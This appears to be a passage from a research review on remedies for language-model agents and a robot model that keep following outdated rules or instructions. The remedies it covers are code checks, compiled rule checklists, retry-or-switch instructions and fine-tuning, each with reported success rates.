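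Code can check a rule without relying on the model's memory, but it has to be updated when the rule changes, or it will miss errors. In another of Zhu's experiments, a program checked each answer and had the model try again if it found a violation. When the program didn't account for the rule's withdrawal, 25% of the answers still followed the old rule, compared with 2.5% when it did.

In *Compile, Don't Memorize*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models turn long documents into a checklist of rules and, where possible, code to check the answers. This raised Kimi K2.5's success rate from 15.4% to 21.4%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's only from 11.9% to 12.4%, and it used nearly three times as many tokens. The tasks weren't agent tasks, and some of the gain may come from the checklist rather than the code. For an agent, code that blocks a forbidden action is more reliable than a reminder if someone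 can write the rule precisely enough, but the agent must still work out what to do instead.

Of the remedies for unannounced rule changes, telling an agent to switch after a failure has the most direct evidence, but it helped only the two stronger models in Ye's test. It also suits that test unusually well, because a failed call there always meant the agent was using the wrong group. Real tools sometimes fail at random. Toh and colleagues ran a version in which 15% of valid calls timed out, and an agent that switched after every failure would have abandoned a working tool each time. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 72% of the timeouts and completed every episode. A better instruction might be to retry once and then switch, though the right number of retries depends on how often the tools fail.

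Training may be necessary for models that don't respond to instructions. During fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues penalized a model for treating a response as equally plausible when its task was replaced with a different one. This reduced perseveration in Qwen3-8B and raised its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. The replacement tasks had to be similar to the originals, since random ones brought little benefit. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) proposes a related method that trains a model to give the same answers in a conversation as it gives when it receives all the information at once.

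Yardımcı reports that training the robot model π0.5 on examples of mid-task switches raised its success rate after late switches from about 1% to between 85% and 92%. A scripted teacher produced those examples by moving the arm towards the new goal and then handing back control. Yardımcı also proposes rewarding a robot only for fulfilling its current instruction, which would remove the need for such examples, but this has not yet been tested.
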